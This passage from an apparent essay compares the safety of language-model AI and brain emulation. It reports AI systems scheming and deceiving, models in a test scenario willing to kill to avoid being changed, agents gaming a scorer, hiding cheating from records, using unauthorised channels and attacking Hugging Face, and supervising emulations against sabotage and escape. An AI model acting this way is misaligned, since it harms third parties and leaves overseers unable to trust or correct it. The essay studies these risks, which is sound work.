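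A humanlike model isn't necessarily friendly, because human writing contains many bad characters, as well as decades of stories about murderous machines. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, and the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from discussions of AI takeover. They think it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training rewarded any such goal. The model seems to have picked one that a secretive AI would have in a story. So writers who warned about indifferent machines supplied some of the material that a model can now use to portray one.

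The account is also hard to refute. Marks and colleagues suggest that when models make mistakes no person would make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, the author is trying to portray a sensible character but lacks the skill. That may well be true, but if every inhuman act is explained this way, it is hard to say what observation would count against the account.

### Predicting people and being one

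Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' summary (2025), the book's thesis is that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default. In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the hope that models will resemble the people whose words they learn from.

*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* describes an excellent actress who learns to predict every drunk in a particular bar. She does not get drunk by doing so. If she did, her predictions would get worse, because she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol, so any process that kept adjusting her brain for accuracy would keep her sober. The paper argues that training a network to predict many people similarly pushes it to become a good predictor, which is quite different from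 being any one of those people.

People predict one another partly by imagining what the other person feels. Yudkowsky and Soares say this works because human brains share a design, so each can serve as a rough model of another. A language model starts with no such resemblance and has to learn about anger from the outside. If engineers trained one entirely on humanity's kind words, it might speak beautifully, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it would still only be performing kindness.

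Marks and colleagues would accept much of this. They too separate the network from the character, and they ascribe goals to the Assistant while doubting that the network has any. The two sides differ over whether anything behind the character has aims of its own. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network is a shoggoth, an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and might one day take it off. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims at all. A network that never departed from the character and had no plans of its own would be as safe as the character, whatever feelings it might have.

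The actress example is therefore a good argument against inferring feelings from words, but a weaker argument for danger. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other...*, another page of the supplement, gives a better one. Suppose someone trains an AI to paint a barn red. It might end up with a preference for red barns, bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from the owner, and most likely for a mixture of these. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but they would lead to different behaviour in an AI that could repaint the county or manufacture approving looks.

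This is the earlier problem of the unlabelled pictures applied to motives, and the reply is similar. Pre-training affects which motive a network picks up, and human text may favour the ordinary one. Post-training that rewards only results works against this, because it rewards whatever gets the result. Chess programs became superhuman by playing against themselves, with no human games to study, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour that does not come from a human character.

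Training can produce something like deception without a deceitful character. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can portray Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Engineers reward it for answering questions well but denying knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to portray a version of Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, both characters are honest, but the system as a whole conceals information the network has, and examining the characters would not reveal this.

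Both sides also cite the same odd behaviour as evidence for their view. Models sometimes describe having hunger pangs or taking a holiday with an ex-wife, and one that ran a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues see the influence of human characters in such remarks, while Yudkowsky and Soares list them as signs of an alien psychology. Because the behaviour fits both accounts, it is only weak evidence for one over the other.

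### Ordinary use

People who call a model friendly can mean that it behaves well in everyday conversations, that it behaves well even when this means failing at its task, or that its values would hold if it became far more capable than any person. Almost all the favourable evidence concerns everyday conversations. Even Yudkowsky and Soares grant, in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, that current models are helpful, or at least harmless, to most users most of the time. This would have surprised a critic in 2006 who expected AI built by the easiest method to be plainly indifferent to its users.

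An AI that behaves well in everyday conversations can still do a lot of harm. If testers sample 10,000 typical conversations and find no serious faults, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the fault rate is below 3 in 10,000. With 100 million conversations a day, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly 30,000 serious faults daily. The testers also learn nothing about unusual conversations, where Yudkowsky and Soares recommend looking.

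As one example, Yudkowsky and Soares cite chatbots that have encouraged users' delusions in long conversations, though the same models describe this as harmful and wrong when asked in the abstract. They take this as early evidence that knowing what is friendly does not guarantee acting on it, as Yudkowsky had argued in 2001. They also allow that a model might lose track of that knowledge many hours into a conversation, which would be a failure of competence more than of motive.

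Once someone has identified a fault and can measure it, reducing it may take little time or computing power. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents worked on ten such faults, including deception, flattery, power seeking and giving in to users who try to trick a model into breaking its rules. For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small open model, and tested them for up to 48 hours. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

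Three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, measured each fault. The score on each was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the retraining closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model whose truthfulness rises from 40 to 70 per cent has closed half of its gap to 100 per cent. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark results using a geometric mean, which falls below the ordinary average when results are uneven. If a model closes 80, 80 and 5 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 55 per cent but the geometric mean is 32 per cent.

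The agents found improvements for all ten faults. The leading methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. This comparison favours the agents, because they kept the best of roughly 150 scored methods, whereas the 28 human researchers submitted ideas they had no chance to test and revise.

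The models' other abilities declined somewhat. Their accuracy at following detailed instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them. The study's check for lost ability did not flag these declines because it used too few questions to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and some 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of its conduct, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training. So few examples should not have brought a model this close to humane conduct if such conduct were a tiny target that training could hit only by luck.

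But the audit measures behavior in scenarios that another AI model invents and judges. The method also can be used only after somebody has noticed a fault and built a test for it, which was the practical problem with Hibbard's list of conditions. Monitors flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts as cheating. In most of these, the agent reran the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in some it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the results that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts.

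### Under pressure

Models behave noticeably worse when good conduct would get in the way of a goal. Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to run a business for maximum profit, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Yudkowsky and Soares report that in a fictional scenario Anthropic built to test self-preservation, nine out of ten models from several companies were willing to kill a person to avoid being changed. They add that the models may only have been acting. Because a model might recognise a contrived plot and supply the expected ending, such tests are a poor guide to how often it would do the same thing in earnest. But a model with real tools could do real harm even if it was only acting out a story.

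The developer of an AI model often decides whether it is fit for release after testing. An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived so readily that outside testers described its behaviour in alarming terms. Anthropic had no results from the same tests for the version it released in May 2025. It inferred from similar scenarios that the released model behaved roughly like others on the market, but reported that extreme actions, though rare, were more common than in its earlier models.

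In July 2026, AI agents did serious real-world harm. While OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control.

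About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings, traces the trouble to an agent that decided it could not solve its task legitimately. Within hours the agents had a general method of cheating. They then worried, mistakenly, that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained that way, and spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate.

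Greenblatt and his colleagues read the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. The most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Others joined to get solutions to particular tasks or access to shared computing resources. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, though many tried to keep their cheating out of the records. Written reasoning may not include everything that led a model to act, but nothing in this account suggests hatred of Hugging Face or a plan to seize power.

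That is close to the indifference Yudkowsky described, with a test score in place of the Riemann Hypothesis. The persona account can explain it too, since the agents also resemble a crowd of students who find the answer sheet and egg one another on. Most of the agents went along. One declined on the ground that another agent's actions were malicious, according to a passage that a reader quoted under the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. So at least one agent could recognise that this was wrong. The roughly 500 agents that stayed out of the attack may have been busy with something else rather than refusing.

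Working in teams may make AI agents less friendly. A summary on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. Most tests of character, however, examine one model talking to one user.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI requested the investigation and limited its scope to activity from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI says agents had already been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. The investigators spent six days at the company, took no payment from it, and wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. Most of the activity came from an internal model and roughly 5 per cent from GPT-5.6 Sol, so the incident is better evidence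 of what current training can produce than of how products in public use behave.

Nobody has yet explained how training produced these motives. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and have the worst ones investigated to find out how, and that it had already documented dozens of others across the major companies. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

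### Far more capable systems

An AI is Friendly in Yudkowsky's sense only if its goals stay good as it changes. Current models do poorly on even a mild version of this requirement, because fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can turn a well-behaved model nasty. An AI that could rewrite itself or train its successors would face much larger changes.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue from evolution that an AI's good conduct now is a poor guide to its conduct later. Natural selection "trained" human beings to reproduce, and for a long time they did. Then they invented contraception, and birth rates collapsed. In an informal online poll, Yudkowsky and Soares offered people the chance to have one of their chromosomes placed in each of a million children for a dollar. A parent passes on 23 chromosomes to each child, so a million chromosomes are the genetic equivalent of about 43,500 children.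 Even so, 49 per cent of more than 1,500 respondents declined. Yudkowsky and Soares caution against taking the poll seriously, but the general observation is sound. People had evolved drives that led to children under the old conditions, and new powers let them satisfy those drives without having children.

The comparison leaves out some advantages that engineers have over evolution. Engineers can, at least crudely, tell a language model what they are training it to do, inspect it for signs of trouble, and stop and retrain it if it goes wrong. Natural selection could do none of this, even after humans invented contraception. These advantages shrink if a system becomes able to hide its motives or prevent its own retraining, and the agents in July were already trying to alter the records people would use to judge them.

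Marks and colleagues say they are unsure whether their persona account will stay accurate. They expect much heavier post-training to leave more room for goals unconnected with any character to develop. Companies increased post-training substantially in 2025, but by February 2026 Marks and colleagues had not noticed the account becoming a worse guide to their models. This was their impression; they had not measured it, and they reported it five months before the attack on Hugging Face.

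Yudkowsky and Soares also warn against assuming that lessons from language models will carry over to superintelligence, since a new method might replace these models altogether. Their warning applies to bad behaviour as well as good, so the failures of 2025 and 2026 do not show that a superintelligence would be hostile or indifferent. Researchers cannot test a system that doesn't exist, and the closest they can come is to check whether good conduct survives each increase in ability. Much of that work remains undone. Chen and colleagues, for instance, did not check whether their repairs would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how companies now make their models more capable.

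## Whether a brain emulation would be safer

Brain emulation appealed to early writers on Friendly AI mainly because human values are familiar. Most people have a fair idea of what their friends value, but nobody can yet predict what values training will give a language model. A faithful copy of a woman who cares about her neighbours would care about them too, without a programmer having to define "neighbour" or "care".

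Most people in their circle seem to have shared the preference. Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* mentions an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of machine intelligence, in which the vast majority thought emulation would allow a safer route to general AI. She gave no numbers, and the participants had probably all heard much the same arguments, so the poll is evidence of little beyond what this group believed. In 2010 Yudkowsky, who expected AI to arrive before uploads, wrote on LessWrong that the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute at least wished "wistfully" for uploads to come first.

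### What an emulation starts with

In her talk, Salamon called emulations "a relatively known quantity" compared with AI. Psychologists have studied people for more than a century and know something about who keeps promises under pressure, and historians know something about which institutions restrain those who don't. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. But Salamon qualified her claim that emulations care about keeping people intact with a "maybe", and then showed a picture of marching soldiers.

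A brain is also hard to rewrite, which might slow the rapid self-improvement that Yudkowsky feared. Salamon thought a brain looks like spaghetti code, with everything tangled together. An emulated engineer who wanted to plan better could not just find her planning module and replace it. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a workshop at which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel called emulation a terrible way to develop self-improving AI. For anyone who fears rapid self-improvement, that is an advantage. Engineers could still improve emulations the way evolution improved brains, by trying variations on thousands of copies and keeping whichever version worked best.

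Another reason, Shulman argued in 2010, is that haste would do much less harm with emulation than with de novo AI. The makers of a de novo AI can save time by neglecting its goals. But he thought an emulation that works at all would have motives fairly close to those of the person it copied, so its makers would have to get the values nearly right to have anything to sell.

### Copies that work but are wrong

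Shulman's reason holds only if errors that spoil an emulation's character also spoil its work. Some errors would do both. Nobody would pay for the work of an emulation that went crazy or attempted suicide, which Hanson thought would probably happen if a brain model got details such as the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong.

But in biology, character can also change while competence mostly survives. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo written with help from an AI model, distinguishes a neuron's moment-to-moment responses from the learning rules that govern how it changes over hours and days. Small errors in the responses may not matter much, since people can lose a good deal of brain tissue and still think and speak. The learning rules look more delicate. Antidepressants alter emotion, lost sleep harms memory, and changing one amino acid in one enzyme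 measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might be recognisably the same person at first but, a month later, resemble someone who had taken a drug every day, so an interview on the first day would not reveal the fault.

If engineers can't measure how a neuron learns, they might train an artificial substitute until the emulation performs well. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay that considers a true emulation mostly aligned, argues that such training produces something useful much more easily than something human. The result might behave just like a person for thirty seconds and then slowly become more alien. It would be partly a de novo AI, and its human origins wouldn't help us predict how that part would behave.

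Shulman came to share some of these worries, warning in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* (2012) that early emulations might resemble "brain-damaged amnesiacs" whose makers had gradually altered them to improve their performance. So emulation has a quick-and-dirty form too, and a business or state that waited for a trustworthy version would risk losing an enormous advantage to one that didn't.

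He proposed putting the untrustworthy emulations to work, under human supervision, on making trustworthy ones. Supervision costs speed, because people have to check for sabotage and attempts to escape. If emulations work 100 times as fast as people, and people still have to do a share s of the work themselves, the whole project speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/100)

| Share left to people | Speed-up | Time for a ten-year project |
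|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5 weeks |
| 1% | 50 | 10 weeks |
| 5% | 17 | 7 months |
| 20% | 4.8 | 25 months |

Even the last row shows a large gain, so needing a good deal of supervision wouldn't defeat the idea. It's less clear that the supervisors could recognise sabotage by minds that know neuroscience better than they do, since a saboteur would only have to leave the learning rules slightly wrong.

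### What a lead would buy

Salamon and Shulman's main argument is that emulations, if the copies are sound, would make a lead in an arms race far more useful. Salamon's example was the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before anyone else. If a project had the same lead and its emulated researchers ran at a thousand times human speed, they could do 4,000 years of work before a rival caught up, and could spend most of that time on safety and still finish first.

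Speed would also change how emulations do AI research. To a researcher running a thousand times faster than normal, a one-day computation would seem to take nearly three years. She would have far more time to think for each unit of computing, so she would lean towards understanding AI designs rather than trying them by brute force. Salamon quoted Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. For emulations the decline would stop, because faster computers would speed up their thinking equally. Emulations could also monitor later, less human AI systems that think too fast for ordinary people to follow.

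The thousandfold speedup is doubtful. In a detailed model, the computers have to update the neurons for every 0.1 milliseconds of brain activity, and all of them must finish one step before any starts the next. At a thousand times natural speed, each step would have to finish in 0.1 microseconds, about a tenth of the time a message takes to cross the computers' network and return. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* therefore puts the limit at about five times natural speed with current connections between chips. At that speed, an emulation could do 20 years of work during a four-year lead. Each emulation would also cost about $40,000 an hour to run. Machines designed for the purpose might do much better, particularly if emulation arrives after decades of further progress in hardware.

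But abundant hardware is also dangerous. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. Hanson had argued similarly in 1994 that the longer people delayed uploading, the cheaper copying would be when it began and the more sudden the change. So the conditions that would make a lead worth thousands of years would also give everyone else the least time to adjust. That may be fine if the leaders are careful, but nothing in the argument ensures that they will be.

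The researchers would also have to stay sane and keep their purpose. Hanson suspected that uploads might go crazy, or gradually lose the ability to learn, after a few hundred or thousand years of experience. Their managers could restart them from younger backups, but the copies would have to learn everything their predecessors had discovered. After 4,000 years of work, a community's values might differ from its founders' as much as ours differ from those of the Bronze Age.

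### Choosing and testing people

Other parts of the case don't require great speed. Because people already understand human psychology fairly well, they could choose candidates for emulation and design institutions before the first emulation exists. Salamon suggested using mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which each person does best by behaving as the designer hopes. For example, a rule might reward any emulation that reports another for making secret copies.

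The keepers of an emulation could test it in ways no employer can test a person. Suppose an official would take a certain bribe one time in a hundred, depending on her mood. A single staged offer would almost certainly fail to reveal this, and she would remember it when the second was made. If she were an emulation, her keepers could restore the same saved copy each time, vary the details a little, and make the offer 300 times. The chance that she would refuse every time is 0.99^300, about 5 per cent. Salamon compared such a system to the Panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates never know when a guard is watching. She called it somewhat dystopian and said moral objections might prevent it.

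Language models can also be copied, reset and run at high speed, and AI companies already put the same model through thousands of staged situations. The 2026 memo argues that researchers can see more of what happens inside these models, and will have put far more effort into designing, aligning and testing them. An emulated official might suspect that she was in a test, just as a language model might. She still differs from a language model in that she began as a person, but this helps only as far as the copy is faithful.

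### A thousand professionals

A perfect copy of a person would have human faults, and people abuse power. Critics on LessWrong made this objection in 2010, arguing that evolution had favoured ancestors who were good at gaining and exploiting power. Randal Koene, founder of the Carboncopies Foundation, raised the possibility at its 2019 workshop that a single bad person could upload himself and become, in Wiley's words, "a hegemonic god, of sorts".

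The LessWrong post that the critics were answering compared two scenarios. In one, scientists build an AI that they believe is friendly, give it the best psychiatric evaluation they can, and connect it to the internet. In the other, they upload a thousand of the best engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and business people. The post argued that the uploads would be safer because the others could stop a few that turned out badly, while there might be nobody who could stop a bad AI.

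If one candidate in a hundred is dangerous and nobody can tell which, a thousand uploads will include about ten dangerous people, who will almost certainly be a minority. But uploads can copy themselves, so who controls the computers soon matters more than who had the majority at the start. If the ten dangerous uploads double in number every day while the rest don't copy themselves, after a week there will be 1,280 dangerous uploads and 990 others. The proportion stays at one in a hundred only if the others copy themselves as fast as the dangerous ones do.

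Eckersley and Sandberg also thought the safety of emulation depended heavily on computer security. They judged that emulation would be comparatively safe if the owners of computing time could enforce their rights to it, but likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time were easy to steal. Publishing the methods openly would make emulation safer if security is good and possibly more dangerous if it is poor. They saw some reason to expect good security, so they tentatively favoured openness. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a reason to be less confident.

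They also suggested, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because scans of more people would then be ready to run once emulation works. That would reduce the chance of Hanson's most unequal outcome, where billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads fill almost every job.

The two-world comparison also assumes that the thousand uploads would fail independently, but they would all have come through the same scanners and run on the same models of neurons. If a fault in the learning rules slowly made uploads paranoid, it might affect all thousand at about the same time, leaving none to restrain the others. Comparing one AI with a thousand people is unfair too, because a world that built many AIs of different designs might get some of the same protection.

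The post conceded that uploads could be worse than AI in one way. An indifferent AI might kill everyone, but an uploaded sociopath with unlimited power might prefer to keep people alive and torture them. Even a low chance of that could outweigh a large reduction in other risks, depending on how much worse than extinction one thinks such torture would be.

### Making a copy more intelligent

Competition might soon push emulations beyond ordinary human abilities. Vladimir Nesov, a frequent LessWrong writer, argued in 2010 that improving emulations would bring back the problem they were supposed to avoid. It is very hard to make a mind more intelligent without affecting what it wants, and keeping its values fixed requires a theory of what they are. Anyone with such a theory could use it to build a Friendly AI. So an upload would either stay much as it was or drift in its values.

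A defender of uploading replied that human values have always changed, and that a little drift could be acceptable if it avoided something much worse. Nesov answered that an upload whose values have changed slightly has no reason to restore the old ones, and that the next change starts from the new ones.

In a simple model, each modification moves a mind's values one unit in a random direction. After n modifications, the values are typically about √n units from where they began, or 100 units after 10,000 modifications. If each modification also pushes them a tenth of a unit in one fixed direction, such as towards working harder, that push alone moves them 1,000 units over the same 10,000 modifications. But if something pulls them 2 per cent of the way back to the starting point each time, random changes typically leave them only about five units away, however many modifications there are.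 The emulation's keepers could supply this pull by comparing each new version with a saved original, provided that their own values didn't change.

At the 2019 workshop, Koene asked several specialists whether emulation would reduce or increase the danger from AI, and they disagreed. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and later two organisations concerned with large-scale risks, doubted that emulation could help people keep up with AI. Wiley reports that he compared this to trying to keep horses competitive with cars. Tallinn also worried that giving up part of an emulation's humanity might bring some advantage, which would lead to very capable emulations that aren't quite human. Goertzel preferred engineered AI, designed with more attention to compassion. Sandberg wanted people to face the dangers of AI early, while the systems were still manageable, because the worst case would be an AI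 that works well until it is too late to stop.

### Wages and the selection of values

The values of the upload population could change even if nobody modified any individual upload. Hanson's 1994 essay gives the example of an uploaded contract lawyer who considers whether to let someone pay for a copy of her. She might agree if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, even if it has to borrow money for its hardware, so long as it can expect to earn enough to repay the loan and live tolerably. The copy then competes with other lawyers and pushes their wages down. As uploads who want a comfortable life stop copying themselves, those who are content with less make up a growing share of the population.

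Suppose lawyers earn $100 an hour, and three of them are uploads willing to make copies. Ann thinks a copy's life is worth living at $50 an hour or more, Ben at $20 and Cass at $6. All three make copies at first, but as the copies push the wage down, Ann stops, then Ben, while Cass continues until it reaches $6. By then nearly all working lawyers are copies of Cass, without anyone changing their values or choosing her for her character. This could happen quickly, since an upload that doubled every month would number 4,096 after a year.

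Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values. Copies could also borrow to learn other trades, so the same thing would happen in professions other than law. In the long run, Hanson expected selection to favour uploads whose choices brought the highest financial return to their line of copies. Such uploads would give up any pleasure that didn't make them more productive. They would regard the end of a copy as little worse than being too drunk to remember a party. Few would have children, since copying a trained adult costs much less than raising a child.

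This is a serious problem for a plan that relies on choosing good people to upload first, because the market would then choose among them by price. Hanson was not alarmed, and pointed out that Cass's copies would be poor because she preferred many poor copies to one rich one, much as parents accept the expense of children. Total wealth would rise, and ordinary people who owned shares in firms that lent to uploads could stop working and still get richer. If politicians had to act, he thought they should tax uploads and copying and compensate the losers rather than ban either.

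Uploads selected for hard work could still be kind, and they might treat ordinary people well. But those people's comfort would depend on having bought shares before their wages fell, and on uploads continuing to respect their property. Hanson admitted that political systems often fail to reach deals that could benefit everyone.

### Copy clans

Shulman expected competition to favour what he called superorganisms, groups of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. A superorganism could save a worker's state when she was most alert, start a copy for each short task, and delete it afterwards. It could teach a million copies by different methods, keep the best and delete the rest. Emulations that cared mainly about their own survival would resist such treatment, and so lose business to those that accepted it.

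Some people might accept it. Shulman cited a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive a teleporter that destroyed her body and built an identical one elsewhere. He also suggested that a soldier ready to die for her country once might be ready to do so a hundred million times if other copies could continue her life.

That willingness would make superorganisms dangerous enemies. Shulman imagined two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. This would be a disaster for ordinary people, but a superorganism could replace its losses on new hardware and would regard them as no worse than the deletions of a normal working day. Uploads could also be unusually vulnerable. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the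 World?* points out that if they all lived in a few giant cities, as Hanson later imagined, a few large bombs could kill them all.

The same loyalty could help keep the peace. Regularly replacing each copy with a fresh one from the same saved state would stop its values from drifting. Rival powers could form joint teams of such copies to inspect each other for forbidden weapons or reckless AI projects, and then reset the inspectors so that they could not reveal any other secrets. In time this might produce a singleton able to restrain the competition that Hanson described. Shulman recognised that it might instead produce a permanent totalitarian state, so he wanted people to select, test and cultivate the first emulations carefully.

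In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that shared values would be costly to maintain, because a copy that is repeatedly reset cannot keep what it learns, and there may be no way to merge copies that have adapted to different jobs. He thought contracts could achieve most of the same coordination more cheaply. For example, an upload could agree before copying herself that a copy's life would end when it could no longer support itself. He expected emulations to form somewhat larger loyal groups than people do, but not one that took over civilisation. His argument is persuasive about ordinary business but less reassuring about war, in which a group that bears heavy costs for a short time may need to win only once.

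In 1994 Hanson answered the fear that uploads would seize everyone's property. He wrote that short people could kill all the tall people tonight if they coordinated, but they don't, partly because some of their best friends are tall and partly because blond people might be next. He concluded that society should integrate uploads as fully as possible. His argument relies on short people having little in common besides their height. Members of a copy clan would have nearly everything in common, so they would find it much easier to act together.

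### Wrongs to emulations

Many of these safeguards would be terrible to do to a person. To make an emulation safe, its keepers might deceive her hundreds of times, erase her memories and end her life when her values began to change. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, write that morally acceptable AI development must avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. Mistreatment is an especially plausible danger for emulations, since a faithful one would behave in every way like someone who could suffer.

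Ethical problems could arise well before anyone emulated a human. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) considers the moral status of emulated animals uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy for judging how to treat them. In Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*, he warns that emulations may have rights but have "existences not worth experiencing", or be unable to express their wishes. The damaged early emulations that Shulman hoped to put to work would be the most likely to have either problem.

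Mistreating uploads could also endanger everyone else. Hanson observed that slaves and other sharply segregated classes have rebelled, and he thought it especially unwise to treat uploads as property.

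## Whether speeding up brain emulation would help

A person can hope that emulation comes before AI and still be right to spend nothing on emulation research. Shulman pointed out in his 2010 LessWrong comment that the technology most likely to lead to a safe outcome need not be the best use of a little more effort. A funder also has to ask how much the money would change which technology comes first, what else it would speed up, and what it could do elsewhere.

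Shulman had three reservations about paying for faster emulation. One was that some of the necessary work may have to start decades early. If nobody can rush the theory behind safe AI, people should start it at once. But emulations would need institutions to govern them, and building the political influence to create those institutions might also take decades. Shulman did not know which work would be harder to speed up.

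He also asked how much warning each technology would give. People with little reason to plan ahead will still respond to a danger they can see coming, so the few who do plan ahead achieve more by preparing for a danger that would arrive suddenly. Emulation would probably give years of warning, because laboratories would have to succeed with a mouse before they tried a human. AI might give less, and if so, working on AI was the better choice for far-sighted people in 2010.

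His other reservation was that the scanning and neuroscience needed for emulation might let engineers build powerful AI well before anyone could run an emulation, a possibility he credited to Shane Legg. Funding brain scanning would then mainly make AI arrive sooner and be more brain-like.

A reader replied that Shulman had only listed open questions, whose answers could count for or against speeding up emulation. That is a fair description of the questions about preparation and warning. But if emulation research also helps people build brain-like AI, that counts against the research unless such AI turns out to be safe.

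### What AI builders could take from an unfinished emulation

Salamon considered which of the technologies needed for brain emulation a funder could speed up. She thought computer hardware was hard to influence, and engineers were already automating brain imaging with some success. Computational neuroscience, which turns the images into working models, seemed the most likely bottleneck, and more research money could help there. But progress in all three would also speed up brain-like AI, and she didn't know whether emulation or brain-like AI would gain more from the same money. She said she was less certain about whether anyone could make emulation come first than about any other part of her argument.

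Some of the results that researchers would reach on the way to a human emulation would be useful to AI builders immediately:

| Partial result | What an AI builder could do with it | What an emulation would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| The rule by which neurons change with experience | Train a machine that might learn from far fewer examples | The wiring and memories of any actual person |
| The design of a circuit that the cortex repeats | Copy it many times inside a new kind of network | The regions that are wired differently |
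| A working model of one region, such as one that stores memories | Attach it to an existing AI system | The rest of the brain, including whatever makes a person care about others |
| A reliable way to turn scans into working models | Copy whichever piece of brain looks useful | A scan of a whole human brain |

An AI builder can benefit from any one of these, but emulating a whole brain requires all of them and more. If a machine can do the work without the parts that make people kind, the builder has no commercial reason to wait for them.

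The argument on the Effective Altruism Forum that emulation research does more harm than good rests on this difference. Its author accepts that a faithful human emulation would be a great help, but argues that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems would make matters worse, because AI companies would use the results and there would be no emulated person to help with the danger. A research programme is likely to end up in that range because scientists will learn to copy the brain in pieces, starting with the easiest. They can reach the surface of the cortex more easily than the structures beneath it, and can record a signal that lasts a millisecond more easily than a change in gene activity that takes hours.

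A project might try to avoid this by keeping everything secret until the whole emulation runs. The essay's author doubts that such a large project could prevent leaks for so many years. The project might instead try to copy the brain without understanding it, as in Hanson's port. But modellers test their methods on small pieces first, and anyone who can copy a whole brain could have copied a small piece of cortex some time earlier.

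A third plan is to model only the brain's fast electrical signals and leave out learning, so that nobody produces the most dangerous knowledge. The result would resemble a person for perhaps a minute, but it could not form new concepts or lasting memories. The author guesses that it would be about as useful as a language model, which people already have. This is a good objection to the plan because it suggests that an emulation is valuable because of largely the same knowledge that makes an unfinished one dangerous.

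Not all emulation research carries the same risk. A connectome does not show how neurons learn, and researchers did not need the worm's connectome to build language models. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2023 that connectomics looks good from an AI-risk standpoint, and the essay's author partly agrees. The author also admits to having no expertise in neuroscience, and says that these opinions are recent and that they did not look very hard for a plan to which the argument would not apply.

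### The least safe route and the second transition

Spillover matters more if brain-like AI is less safe than other AI, and Bostrom ranked it as the least safe of the three routes in *Superintelligence*. Eth (2017) explains why in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*. A brain-like AI would be messier than one designed from scratch, and so harder to align with any chosen values, and it would not inherit human compassion. An emulation would be messier still, but it would have the values of the person it was copied from. Eth drew expected safety as a J-shaped curve, which falls at first as designs become more like a brain, then rises steeply once they are similar enough to include human values.

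The left-hand side of that curve looks less convincing now than it did in 2017. It assumes that de novo AI would be fairly tidy, but the makers of language models can explain only a little of what goes on inside them. A brain-like system might even be easier to inspect if neuroscientists already knew what its parts did. A table in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) lists more interpretable and controllable systems as a possible benefit of brain-like AI, and faster development of unaligned AI as a risk.

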